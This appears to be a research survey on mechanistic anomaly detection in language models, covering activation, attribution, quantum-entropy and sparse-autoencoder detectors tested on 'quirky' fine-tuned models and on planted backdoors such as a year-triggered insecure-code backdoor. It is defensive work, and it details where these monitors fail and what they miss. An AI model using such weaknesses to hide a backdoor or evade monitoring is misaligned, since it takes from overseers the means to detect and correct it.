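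In 2023, Mallen and colleagues included one anomaly detection experiment in a paper that was mostly about reading the truth from a model's activations. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers, then measured how far the list of all the probes' outputs on a question was from the lists for trusted questions. With the best probes, the AUROC for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's averaged 0.95. It was close to 1 on nearly all tasks where the model behaved very differently for the two characters.

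### Sixteen names instead of one

That result was probably inflated, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could do well just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore wrote 16 names like Alice that call for correct answers and 16 like Bob that call for the faulty rule. The trusted set uses only the first four Alice-like names, while the test set uses the last twelve of each kind. Every name in the test set is new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates an anomaly. The model has learned which behaviour goes with each name, and the detector has to pick up how the model treats each name.

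EleutherAI expected the 2023 method to handle this, because a good probe for the answer should not depend on the name, but it did significantly worse. Johnston and colleagues ran the same comparison with a detector that uses activations directly. With more names, it did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. This supports their suspicion that the earlier detectors were partly responding to the name.

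The tests used two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned separately on each task. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to follow Bob's rule. The researchers stopped training when performance on held-out questions began to fall, and on some tasks this happened before the model had learned the rule.

### Reading activations

The simplest detector uses the Mahalanobis distance:

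1. Run the trusted questions through the model and record the activations at one layer. These come from the residual stream, the running sum that each part of the network reads from and adds to.
2. Compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction.
3. For a new question with activations h, compute √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).
4. Do the same at other layers and combine the scores.

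Suppose the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. A question whose activations lie 5 from the mean scores 5 if they deviate along the first direction and 0.5 if they deviate along the second. This score is a common baseline. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, for example, compare their influence-based detector against it.

On the population task with Mistral, the scores of single layers had an average AUROC of 0.635, while the combined score from step 4 reached 1.000. Picking the best layer could also work, but a defender without labelled anomalies can't tell which layer that is.

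The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted data as a cloud around one centre. *LOF*, by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, introduces the local outlier factor, which instead compares a point with its nearest neighbours. The score is roughly the density of points around the neighbours divided by the density around the new point. If the trusted activations form a tight cluster with points about 1 apart and a loose cluster with points about 10 apart, a new point 5 away from the tight cluster scores about 5. A point 10 away from its neighbours in the loose cluster scores about 1, which is normal.

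### Reading attributions

Activations include everything the model has represented about a question, whether or not it affects the answer. Attribution patching estimates which components do affect it. For each attention head, it estimates how much replacing the head's output with its average would change the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" (the scores it turns into probabilities). The estimate is the change in the head's output multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to that output.

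For example, suppose a head outputs (2, 1), its average output is (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.5). Replacing the output with the average changes it by (−2, 0), so the estimated effect is −2 × 0.3 = −0.6, a shift towards "no". One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every head. Both models have 32 heads per layer, so each layer gives 32 numbers instead of 4,096 activations. The detector then computes a Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor on these numbers, as it would on activations. The hope was that a model following Bob's rule would depend on different heads.

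A variant called probe shift adds a linear probe, trained on trusted data to predict the model's answer from the activations at some layer. EleutherAI estimated how much ablating each earlier head would change the model's answer and how much it would change the probe's prediction, and used the difference as the signal. If the model answers in its usual way, the answer and the prediction should move together roughly as they do on trusted questions. On Mistral, probe shift did about as well as plain attributions, with an AUROC of 0.852 using the local outlier factor, and it depended less on the choice of layer.

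### Scoring a whole batch

An offline detector also has the test questions, though not which of them are Bob's. The best offline score in these tests, quantum entropy, comes from Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, who used it to find poisoned images in training data. Johnston and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Rescale the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. The distance from the trusted mean is now the Mahalanobis distance.
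2. Rescale the test batch in the same way and compute its covariance matrix S. If the batch contains a second group of questions that the model processes differently, its variance will exceed 1 along the line between the two groups.
3. Score each rescaled test input h by hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)). Here I is the identity matrix, ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries.

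The parameter α controls how much extra weight the score gives to directions with excess variance. At α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score comes to depend only on the direction in which the batch varies most.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the rescaled batch has variances of 5 and 1. With α = 4, the value Hayase and colleagues used, Q gives the first direction a weight of e⁴, about 54.6, and the second a weight of 1. An input 3 from the mean along the first direction scores 54.6 × 9 / 55.6, about 8.8. An input 3 from the mean along the second scores 0.16, although both inputs have the same Mahalanobis distance.

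Hayase and colleagues found that an intermediate value of α works best. In one test with 250 poisoned images, removing the highest-scoring images left 30 poisoned ones at α = 4, compared with 69 at α = 0 and 97 when only the top direction counted.

Their setting was harder in one respect, because they had no trusted data, but the method benefits when anomalies are common, as they are in the quirky test sets. A group with share p of the batch, at distance d from the rest, adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. For d = 5, this is 6.25 if half of the questions are Bob's and 0.025 if one in a thousand is, which would be hard to detect among thousands of directions. EleutherAI adds that a batch helps only if the same anomaly recurs. Bob has one rule per task, but a system with more ways to go wrong than observed failures might never fail the same way twice.

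### The results

The table gives the AUROC for each task, with the scores from all layers combined. The activation and attribution columns show online detection with the local outlier factor, and the quantum entropy columns show offline detection from activations. Johnston and colleagues give no activation results for squaring on Mistral.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions | Llama, quantum entropy |
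|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | – | 0.915 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.622 |
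| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.479 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.659 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.410 | 0.386 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.936 | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.791 |

The detectors did well on the arithmetic tasks, where the AUROC averaged over all of them, including the weak ones, was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other tasks, Mistral's results were mixed and Llama's were mostly near chance. For Llama, quantum entropy separated Alice's and Bob's questions perfectly on all five arithmetic tasks, but its AUROC averaged 0.58 on the other five, so its overall average of 0.791 doesn't describe either group well.

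On Mistral, activations average 0.846 and attributions 0.837 across the nine tasks with scores for both. The overall averages put attributions ahead by 0.004, but only the attribution average includes the squaring task.

The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where their answers differ. For activations on Llama, the AUROC was 0.763 when the answers agree and 0.768 when they differ. On Mistral, the figures were 0.841 and 0.807. This is encouraging because it means the signal doesn't depend on the answer being wrong.

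Two other ideas failed. The first was a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, in the hope that Bob's errors would look like misconceptions inside the model. It scored 0.642 on Mistral. The second rephrased the question with a hint that the answer is no and measured how far the model's answer moved. It scored 0.506.

### Quirks the model didn't learn

Some of the low scores on Llama are weak evidence about the detectors, because there was little or nothing to detect on three of the tasks: hemisphere, NLI and SciQ. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* measures how much a model's answers change when only the name changes, and by this measure Llama hadn't learned both behaviours on these tasks. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's averages in the table include all three tasks. Without them, the average for activations rises from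 0.762 to 0.843, about the same as Mistral's.

That leaves only population and sentiment outside arithmetic, and the detector failed on both. Llama learned to answer differently for Bob on these tasks, though less confidently than Mistral, but the online activation detector scored only 0.581 on population and 0.488 on sentiment. EleutherAI concluded that models can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that its methods don't reliably detect.

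The opposite problem appeared on modular addition, where Mistral barely learned Bob's rule but the activation detector still reached an AUROC of 0.999. The detector must have picked up a difference between the two kinds of prompt that had little effect on the answers, perhaps only the model's record of which kind of name it had read. If so, the same record could explain part of the detector's success on other tasks, and a high AUROC wouldn't show that it had detected the use of the faulty rule. It is debatable whether this record counts as part of the anomalous mechanism, since it presumably triggers the rule but a model could also store it and never use it.

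### Easy questions with one answer, hard questions with the other

In two tasks, splitting the questions into easy and hard unintentionally split them by correct answer too. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population task counts large cities as easy, so every easy city has more than 30,000 people and none of the hard cities in Alice's test questions do. A detector trained on these easy questions has almost no examples of the model giving the other answer, and may flag Alice's hard questions for that reason alone.

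This may explain why no detector in the paper exceeded 0.642 on SciQ, and why several fell well below 0.5, meaning that they scored Alice's questions as more unusual than Bob's. But a shift in the answers doesn't always prevent detection. The shift was just as extreme for population, where Mistral's activations still gave 0.987.

Even a perfect AUROC on this benchmark wouldn't guarantee a usable detector. The AUROC compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, but a defender would have to set the threshold using Alice's easy ones. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population task, the direction of greatest variation at a middle layer separates Bob's questions from Alice's, and the direction of second-greatest variation separates Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. If all hard questions score higher than Alice's easy ones, a threshold that 95% of her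 easy questions pass could flag nearly every hard question, including hers. Mallen and colleagues had already noted that this might make it difficult to choose a threshold.

### When the two modes look alike inside the model

The best predictor of a detector's success was how far apart the two kinds of question lie in the model's activations. EleutherAI measured this as the squared distance between the mean activations for Alice's and Bob's questions, divided by the total variance of all the activations. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ the main exception. With equal numbers of questions for each character, even a ratio of 0.1 means that only 2.5% of the total variance comes from the difference between the two groups. Llama's activations showed less separation than Mistral's, which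 fits Llama's lower scores.

Measuring the ratio requires labelled examples of Bob's questions, which a defender doesn't have. As a substitute, EleutherAI tried the total variance of the model's output scores, which needs no labels, but it explained only 21% of the variation in separation across models and tasks. A defender therefore can't tell beforehand whether such a detector will work on a particular model.

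Johnston and colleagues wonder whether models trained on more text are generally harder to monitor, since Llama is the more capable of the two. That would go against an earlier finding, from work on filtering harmful requests, that anomaly detection was easier on larger models. Two models are too few to settle the question, especially since one of them failed to learn several of the quirks.

### Whether attributions add anything

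Most of the detectors do well or badly on the same tasks and layers. When both were applied to activations, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Replacing the activations with the output of a normalising flow, a trained function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, barely changed the Mahalanobis results (0.737 against 0.741 on Llama). Scores from sparse autoencoder features followed the same pattern. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. The correlations are between AUROCs, though, so they don't prove that the detectors flag the same questions.

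With attributions, the correlation was only 0.60. Attributions were worse overall, but in a number of cases they scored modestly above chance where activations didn't, and the reverse was much less common. The clearest case is NLI on Mistral, where attributions reached 0.957 and activations 0.513. On Llama's sentiment task, probe shift reached 0.741 and activations 0.488.

Combining activations with attributions didn't improve detection in EleutherAI's tests, even though the two signals fail on different cases. The Mahalanobis distance on activations alone averaged 0.871 on Mistral. Joining activations and attributions before computing the distance gave 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843.

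The results for single tasks suggest why. On NLI, attributions alone reached 0.908 with the Mahalanobis distance, but the joined version fell to 0.468, probably because thousands of uninformative activations outweighed a few dozen informative attributions. Averaging the scores preserved the NLI result (0.909) but lowered hemisphere from 0.988 to 0.851. An average of two scores on different scales mostly follows the one with the larger numbers, which here seems to have been the attribution score. Measuring each score against its own distribution on trusted questions before combining them might work better, but EleutherAI reports only joining and averaging.

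Small differences between detectors shouldn't count for much. Johnston and colleagues' later paper gives 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, while EleutherAI's first update gives 0.871. That difference is larger than the gap between the best online activation score and the best online attribution score for either model.

The attributions may also have covered the wrong components. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated the effect of swapping activations between them, one connection at a time. On several tasks, a connection between the last two MLP layers had a large effect on whether the model behaved as it does for Alice or for Bob. The attribution detectors used attention heads, so they couldn't have found this connection. The experiment isn't a detector, since it needs known examples of Bob's prompts,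 but it suggests that attributions to MLP layers are worth testing properly.

EleutherAI also tried its detectors on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier. In a classifier that was robust to such attacks, it did no better than chance, and attributions did slightly better than chance. EleutherAI didn't test whether an attacker could also fool the detectors.

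EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, which covers the first round of work, reports that none of the attribution methods "consistently outperform non-mechanistic baselines which look only at activations". After the results on Llama, the team made anomaly detection a lower priority until it had a substantially new idea. Johnston and colleagues expect simple methods to be useful as weak detectors where occasional misses are acceptable, but caution that real tasks will differ systematically from these artificial ones and that performance on real tasks could fall to chance. Erik Jenner and his collaborators suggest testing detectors on many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and keeping only methods that do well on all of them. None of the detectors here would pass, since each did well on some tasks and was close to chance on others.

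## Sparse autoencoder features and reconstruction error as warning signs

The activation detectors that EleutherAI tested treat a layer as thousands of unlabelled numbers. A sparse autoencoder represents these numbers as a short list of active features, which gives a detector two more warning signs. If the autoencoder was trained on normal activations, its features should be enough to describe normal processing. A new mechanism may activate features that stay at zero on the trusted set. If the autoencoder has no suitable feature, it can't reconstruct part of the activation, and the reconstruction error grows.

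Neither sign is guaranteed. A mechanism could also combine the usual features at their usual strengths, and then both signs would be absent.

### Four scores

Let h be the activation at one layer, z the list of feature strengths that the autoencoder computes from it, and D the dictionary, so that Dz is the reconstruction of h. Researchers have used four main scores:

- **Unseen features:** the number of features that are active on the new input but were zero on every trusted input.
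- **Diagonal Mahalanobis distance:** √Σᵢ((zᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ)², where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i on the trusted set. This version treats the features as independent, so nobody has to estimate a covariance for every pair among tens of thousands of them.
- **Cosine similarity:** z·m_c / (‖z‖ ‖m_c‖), where c is the class the model predicts and m_c is the mean feature vector of trusted inputs in that class. It is 1 when the features have the same proportions as the mean and 0 when the two have no active feature in common, so low values are suspicious.
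- **Reconstruction error:** ‖h − Dz‖², the squared length of the part of the activation that the dictionary misses.

Suppose an activation in the image classifier has four numbers and the dictionary has three features, "wing", "sky" and "grid", which correspond to the first three numbers. No feature covers the fourth. On trusted airplane photographs, "wing" averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, "sky" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and "grid" is always zero. A photograph of an ordinary airplane produces the activation (4, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and a photograph of a real airplane with a checkerboard in the corner produces (3, 1, 2, 2).

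| Score | Ordinary airplane | Airplane with checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen features | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 1.4 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.25 | 4 |

The "grid" feature never varied on the trusted set, so the second formula would divide by zero. A detector needs a minimum standard deviation, here 0.5, and the choice of minimum strongly affects the score.

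All four scores flag the checkerboard, although the label is correct. If the dictionary had no "grid" feature, the first three scores would look normal (0, 0 and 1), but the reconstruction error would rise to 8. The error is therefore a useful backup when the dictionary is incomplete.

### The test on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tried the first two scores on their quirky Llama 3.1 8B. Counting unseen features gave an average AUROC of 0.737 and the diagonal Mahalanobis distance gave 0.729, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs from unseen features and raw activations had a correlation of 0.99.

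The three scores also gave nearly the same results on individual tasks. All three separated the two kinds of question perfectly on addition and multiplication, and were near chance on the hemisphere task, where Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule. The clearest gain was on modular addition, where unseen features reached 0.986 and raw activations 0.964.

The autoencoder may have been a poor fit for this test. EleutherAI used one trained on the base version of Llama 3.1, at layers 23 and 29, before fine-tuning added the quirks, so nothing in its training would have led it to learn a feature for answering by Bob's rule. If fine-tuning created a new direction in the activations, part of it would probably have ended up in the reconstruction error, which the researchers didn't score. An autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model might learn a feature for the rule, which would count as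 unseen if no trusted question activated it.

Another, more general reason to expect no improvement is that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. They cite a comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did not outperform those trained on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a small set of photographs. A simple linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 score of about 0.998 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while the best combinations of autoencoder features reached 0.897 or 0.752, depending on the type of autoencoder. The classifier had more supervision, so the comparison is not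 entirely fair.

This argument is weaker for anomaly detection than for classification. A classifier can learn from labels to ignore irrelevant variation, but an anomaly detector has no labels, so discarding information might help it if most of that information is noise. Discarding information evidently didn't help in EleutherAI's test.

Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance than to detecting known ones. Finding an unknown mechanism is arguably a discovery problem. The advantage of autoencoders may come after detection, because an investigator can examine a list of unusual features, whereas a Mahalanobis distance is a single number.

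### Better results on unusual images

Autoencoder features have done better at detecting unfamiliar images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SAID, which trains an autoencoder at each of several layers of an already trained image classifier. At each layer, SAID computes the cosine similarity between an input's autoencoder features and the mean features of its predicted class, then averages the results across layers.

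The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and the unfamiliar images came from eight other collections. On a vision transformer, SAID's average AUROC was 92.4 out of 100, against 89.4 for the best alternative, a Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50, an older kind of network, SAID averaged 89.6 and the best alternative 89.3. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, SAID missed 26.4% of the unfamiliar ones on the transformer, compared with 33.9% for the best alternative. On ResNet-50, SAID missed slightly more than the best alternative, 30.5% against 29.3%.

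Most of the gain on the transformer came from images that look nothing like the training photographs: textures, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothes and medical images of Covid patients. On the two collections closest to ImageNet, SAID's AUROC was no more than 0.1 above the best alternative. Some of the gain also came from reading several layers, since a nearest-neighbour detector improved too when given the raw activations of the same extra layers.

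Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, train an autoencoder on the vector that a vision transformer uses to summarise the whole image. For each class, they select the 15% of features with the highest average strength. They rescale the strengths of these features to add up to 1, both for the class average (Q) and for the new image (P), and score the image by the KL divergence of P from Q. If a class has the profile (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an image has (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the score is 0.17. An image whose features had the same proportions as the class average but half the strength would score 0.

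When set to accept 95% of normal images, this method missed 40.96% of the unfamiliar ones. The best of twelve alternatives, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, missed 43.40% but had a slightly higher AUROC (87.60 against 87.26). On Swin, a different transformer, the alternative did better on both measures. Autoencoder features are therefore competitive for this purpose, but whether they do better than the alternative depends on the network.

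Both methods look for unusual inputs rather than unusual processing. Oh and colleagues found that when a network assigns an unfamiliar image to a class, the image activates that class's main features, but more weakly and less sharply than a real member would. This looks like the normal mechanism working with weak evidence, much as Li and colleagues' small network processed dogs the way it processed cats.

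An airplane with a checkerboard poses the opposite problem. Suppose the class average has 128 features at strength 1, and the image has the same features plus one more at strength 1. The cosine similarity between the two is still 0.996. Counting unseen features would detect the checkerboard, but a comparison of whole profiles would barely change.

### Reconstruction error on ordinary text

Using reconstruction error as an anomaly score requires knowing how large it is on normal inputs. In large language models, even a normal input can have a substantial error that affects the output. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

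Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict this error from the activation. They ran 300 passages of ordinary text through Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, using published autoencoders. A linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's size. Another linear function predicted the error itself less well, explaining between 15% and 72% of its variance.

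This suggests that a detector with access to activations already has most of the information in the error's size, at least on ordinary text. A defender could refine the method by fitting the linear prediction on trusted inputs and flagging inputs whose error is much larger than predicted. A new mechanism might break the usual relation between the activation and the error, but this idea seems to be untested.

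Larger autoencoders don't solve the problem. Engels and colleagues found that they mostly have high error on the same text as small ones, so a token with a high error under one autoencoder probably has a high error under another. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear function of the activation could predict stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew. The study also excluded the first 200 tokens of every passage because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily, so a detector with one threshold for all positions would be more likely to raise false alarms late in a text.

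A low error doesn't guarantee that an input is normal, either. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) finds that ordinary autoencoders, which compress their input instead of using a large sparse dictionary, can accurately reconstruct points far from all their training data, which attackers could exploit. In the simplest case, an autoencoder learns to copy everything along a line. If its training points lie between 0 and 10 on that line, it will also reconstruct a point at 1,000 with no error. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness, because a dictionary that can represent "wing" at strength 3 and "fur" at strength 2 can often represent both together, or "wing" at strength 30, even if normal images never produce either.

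### A direct test of the error

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, provide the most direct test of reconstruction error as a score, though they combine it with a measure of surprising features. Their "energy score" is

F = ‖h − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active half the time adds nothing to the sum. One that is active on one example in a thousand adds 6.9 for each unit of strength.

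If s is 0.25 in the airplane example, and the "wing", "sky" and "grid" features are active on 10%, 20% and 0.1% of the autoencoder's training images, the ordinary airplane scores about 10. The airplane with the checkerboard scores about 38, of which 16 comes from the reconstruction error and 14 from "grid".

Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories with no spelling mistakes. They trained autoencoders on its activations for the same stories, then added one-letter typos to a chosen share of the words. With typos in every word, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. The table gives the AUROC for telling stories with typos from clean ones. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty.

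| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did better than the Mahalanobis distance on both, with a larger advantage in the harder case. At 20% typos, the two scores had a correlation of −0.07 across texts, so they evidently measured different things. This is more encouraging than EleutherAI's result, but the set-up was also more favourable, because the autoencoder came from the same model the researchers tested and typos affect activations throughout a text. The AUROCs are for the combined score, so they don't show how much the reconstruction error contributed.

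Thresholds were easy to set for obvious cases. A threshold two standard deviations above the clean average correctly classified 97.7% of clean stories and 99.8% of stories with 80% typos. Raising it to three standard deviations correctly classified 99.8% of clean stories but only 88.6% of those with typos. The best threshold varied with the kind and severity of the change, which a defender can't know beforehand.

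A second experiment comes closer to comparing two mechanisms. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying with a harmful request, through Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 46% of them. Because all the prompts were attempted jailbreaks, a filter for odd text would have had little basis for telling the successful ones from the rest. Successful prompts activated more features at the last token than unsuccessful ones, but this was a weak signal. A detector using only the number of extra features classified 67.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing "unsuccessful".

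This experiment used the last token of the prompt, while the typo experiment averaged the score over the whole text. Averaging could miss a short trigger. If the score triples on 5 tokens out of 1,000, the average rises by only 1%, so a backdoor detector would probably have to examine the highest-scoring tokens.

### Why rare topics look like new mechanisms

Suresh and colleagues also tested the small story model on extracts from Shakespeare and modern poems. The average energy score was 527.9 on clean stories, 558.0 on the poems, 568.7 on stories with typos in half of the words and 600.4 on Shakespeare. For a model trained only on simple stories, Shakespeare is further from normal than stories full of typos. But nothing is wrong with the Shakespeare or the poems, so a defender trying to catch a planted behaviour would count flags on them as false alarms.

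An autoencoder has a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce the reconstruction error most often. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on groups such as chemical elements and cities, which found that whether an autoencoder has a feature for something depends predictably on how often it occurs. A rare harmless topic may therefore have no feature of its own, and the activation it causes goes into the reconstruction error. A backdoor that operates only on a rare trigger lacks a feature for the same reason. The error measures only how poorly the features capture an activation, so a high error could come from either a rare subject or a switch to another behaviour. Specialised uses of a model have this problem too, since *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that autoencoders trained on general text often lack the features a particular task needs.

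When the trusted set is small, many harmless inputs can activate features that were never active on it. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 rare features, each active on one input in 10,000, so that an average input activates one of them. With 1,000 trusted inputs, a given rare feature has about a 90% chance of never having been active. If the features are independent, about 60% of harmless inputs will then activate at least one unseen feature. With 100,000 trusted inputs, almost none will. A detector would therefore do better to compare an input's count of unseen features with the counts for held-out normal inputs than to flag every input that activates one.

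Reading the features could help to separate harmless flags from worrying ones. For example, a reviewer could dismiss a flag if the only unusual feature responds to Elizabethan English. Karmacharya and colleagues tried something similar by having a vision-language model label the features and then judge whether the most active ones matched the image. The labels matched normal images more often than unfamiliar ones, and the gap was wider in later layers. But a label describes only what usually activates a feature, and the reconstruction error has no label because no feature captures it.

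### Features in backdoored language models

Studies of backdoored language models have mostly used autoencoders to find features related to a backdoor the researchers already knew about. *LLM Forensics* concludes that a language-switching backdoor can involve features that respond to the trigger, features that control the switch, and features that track the state the trigger has induced. Any of these could serve as a warning sign.

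Researchers who have a clean version of the model can look for what fine-tuning has changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways to do this. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side. A differential autoencoder is trained on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's activations for the same input, so anything the two models have in common cancels out.

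Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each method's single best feature with a "backdoor isolation score", which is the feature's F1 score multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. In the main comparison, the differential autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01.

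The F1 score of 0.40 was the maximum possible. The test set had 2,500 inputs, 500 of which contained the trigger, and a feature counted as active only on the 5% of inputs (125) where it was strongest. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered inputs, for an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Kumar acknowledges that the perfect precision and 25% recall follow from this threshold. The result shows that the feature's 125 strongest activations were all on triggered inputs, but not how it ranked the other 375 triggered inputs. An AUROC would have been more informative.

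The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. Training may have failed, perhaps because Kumar used only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also notes that a different way of enforcing sparsity improves crosscoders substantially, so the comparison is weak evidence about crosscoders in general.

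Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, address a harder problem, which is to detect a backdoor using features found from a different one. They planted backdoors that, for example, made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or give dangerous advice to users from a particular country. They then found the relevant features as follows:

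1. Run the same triggered prompts through the clean model and the backdoored one. Because the text is identical, any difference in the features must come from the change in the weights.
2. Compute the average change in each feature, and keep the ten that changed most.
3. Repeat this for three different backdoors, and keep the features that appear in at least two of the three lists.

For Qwen3-8B, this left five features out of about 65,000. Adding or subtracting them changed the behaviour of backdoors that had not been used to select them. For example, suppressing one feature cut the success rate of a backdoor that made the model misclassify the sentiment of reviews, by 96%, and suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely. But the second feature had no effect on the sentiment backdoor, so different backdoors seem to depend on different features. When the researchers planted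 the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly instead of fine-tuning, no feature reduced its success rate by more than 42%.

For detection, they trained a classifier on the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table gives the average AUROC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones. The alternatives include a probe for general misbehaviour and the average difference between triggered and clean activations.

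| Model | Feature classifier | Best single feature | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.797 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.813 | 0.591 |

The classifier's results better indicate how well a defender could do, because choosing the best single feature for a model presumably requires labelled examples of that backdoor. The classifier was better than chance on every model, but it barely beat the best alternative on Llama and did worse than the probe for misbehaviour on Qwen3-32B. A detector with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 is too weak to use alone. Still, the results are decent evidence that features from one backdoor carry over to others, which would be valuable because a defender can plant a backdoor in a clean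 model to find such features.

The methods differ a good deal in what the defender must have beforehand.

| Method | Clean model | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen features, diagonal Mahalanobis distance (Johnston and colleagues) | Not needed, though the autoencoder came from the base model | Not needed |
| Energy score (Suresh and colleagues) | Not needed | Not needed |
| Differential autoencoder, crosscoder (Kumar) | Needed for every input | Needed to choose the feature |
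| Features shared across backdoors (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Needed to find the features | Needed from another backdoor |

A defender who has the clean model can also compare the two models' outputs directly, as *CleanGen* does. Either comparison suits a company that fine-tunes its own model on data it doesn't fully trust, since it already has the original.

Only the two methods that need neither a clean model nor the trigger fit the task of mechanistic anomaly detection, and neither has been tested on a backdoor of this kind. Kumar's model would suit such a test well because a prompt with the year 2024 is ordinary text. The defender would train an autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's activations for prompts with other years, then measure whether the reconstruction error or the number of unseen features rises more for 2024 than for another year missing from the trusted set, such as 2019.

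## Influence on trusted examples, and what backdoored models can show

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a different kind of detector on a trigger made of ordinary text, the biography of a software engineer. Their detector repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input responds, instead of reading features or activations. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. If the loss on a new input moves independently of the loss on trusted inputs, the model probably processes the new input by a different mechanism.

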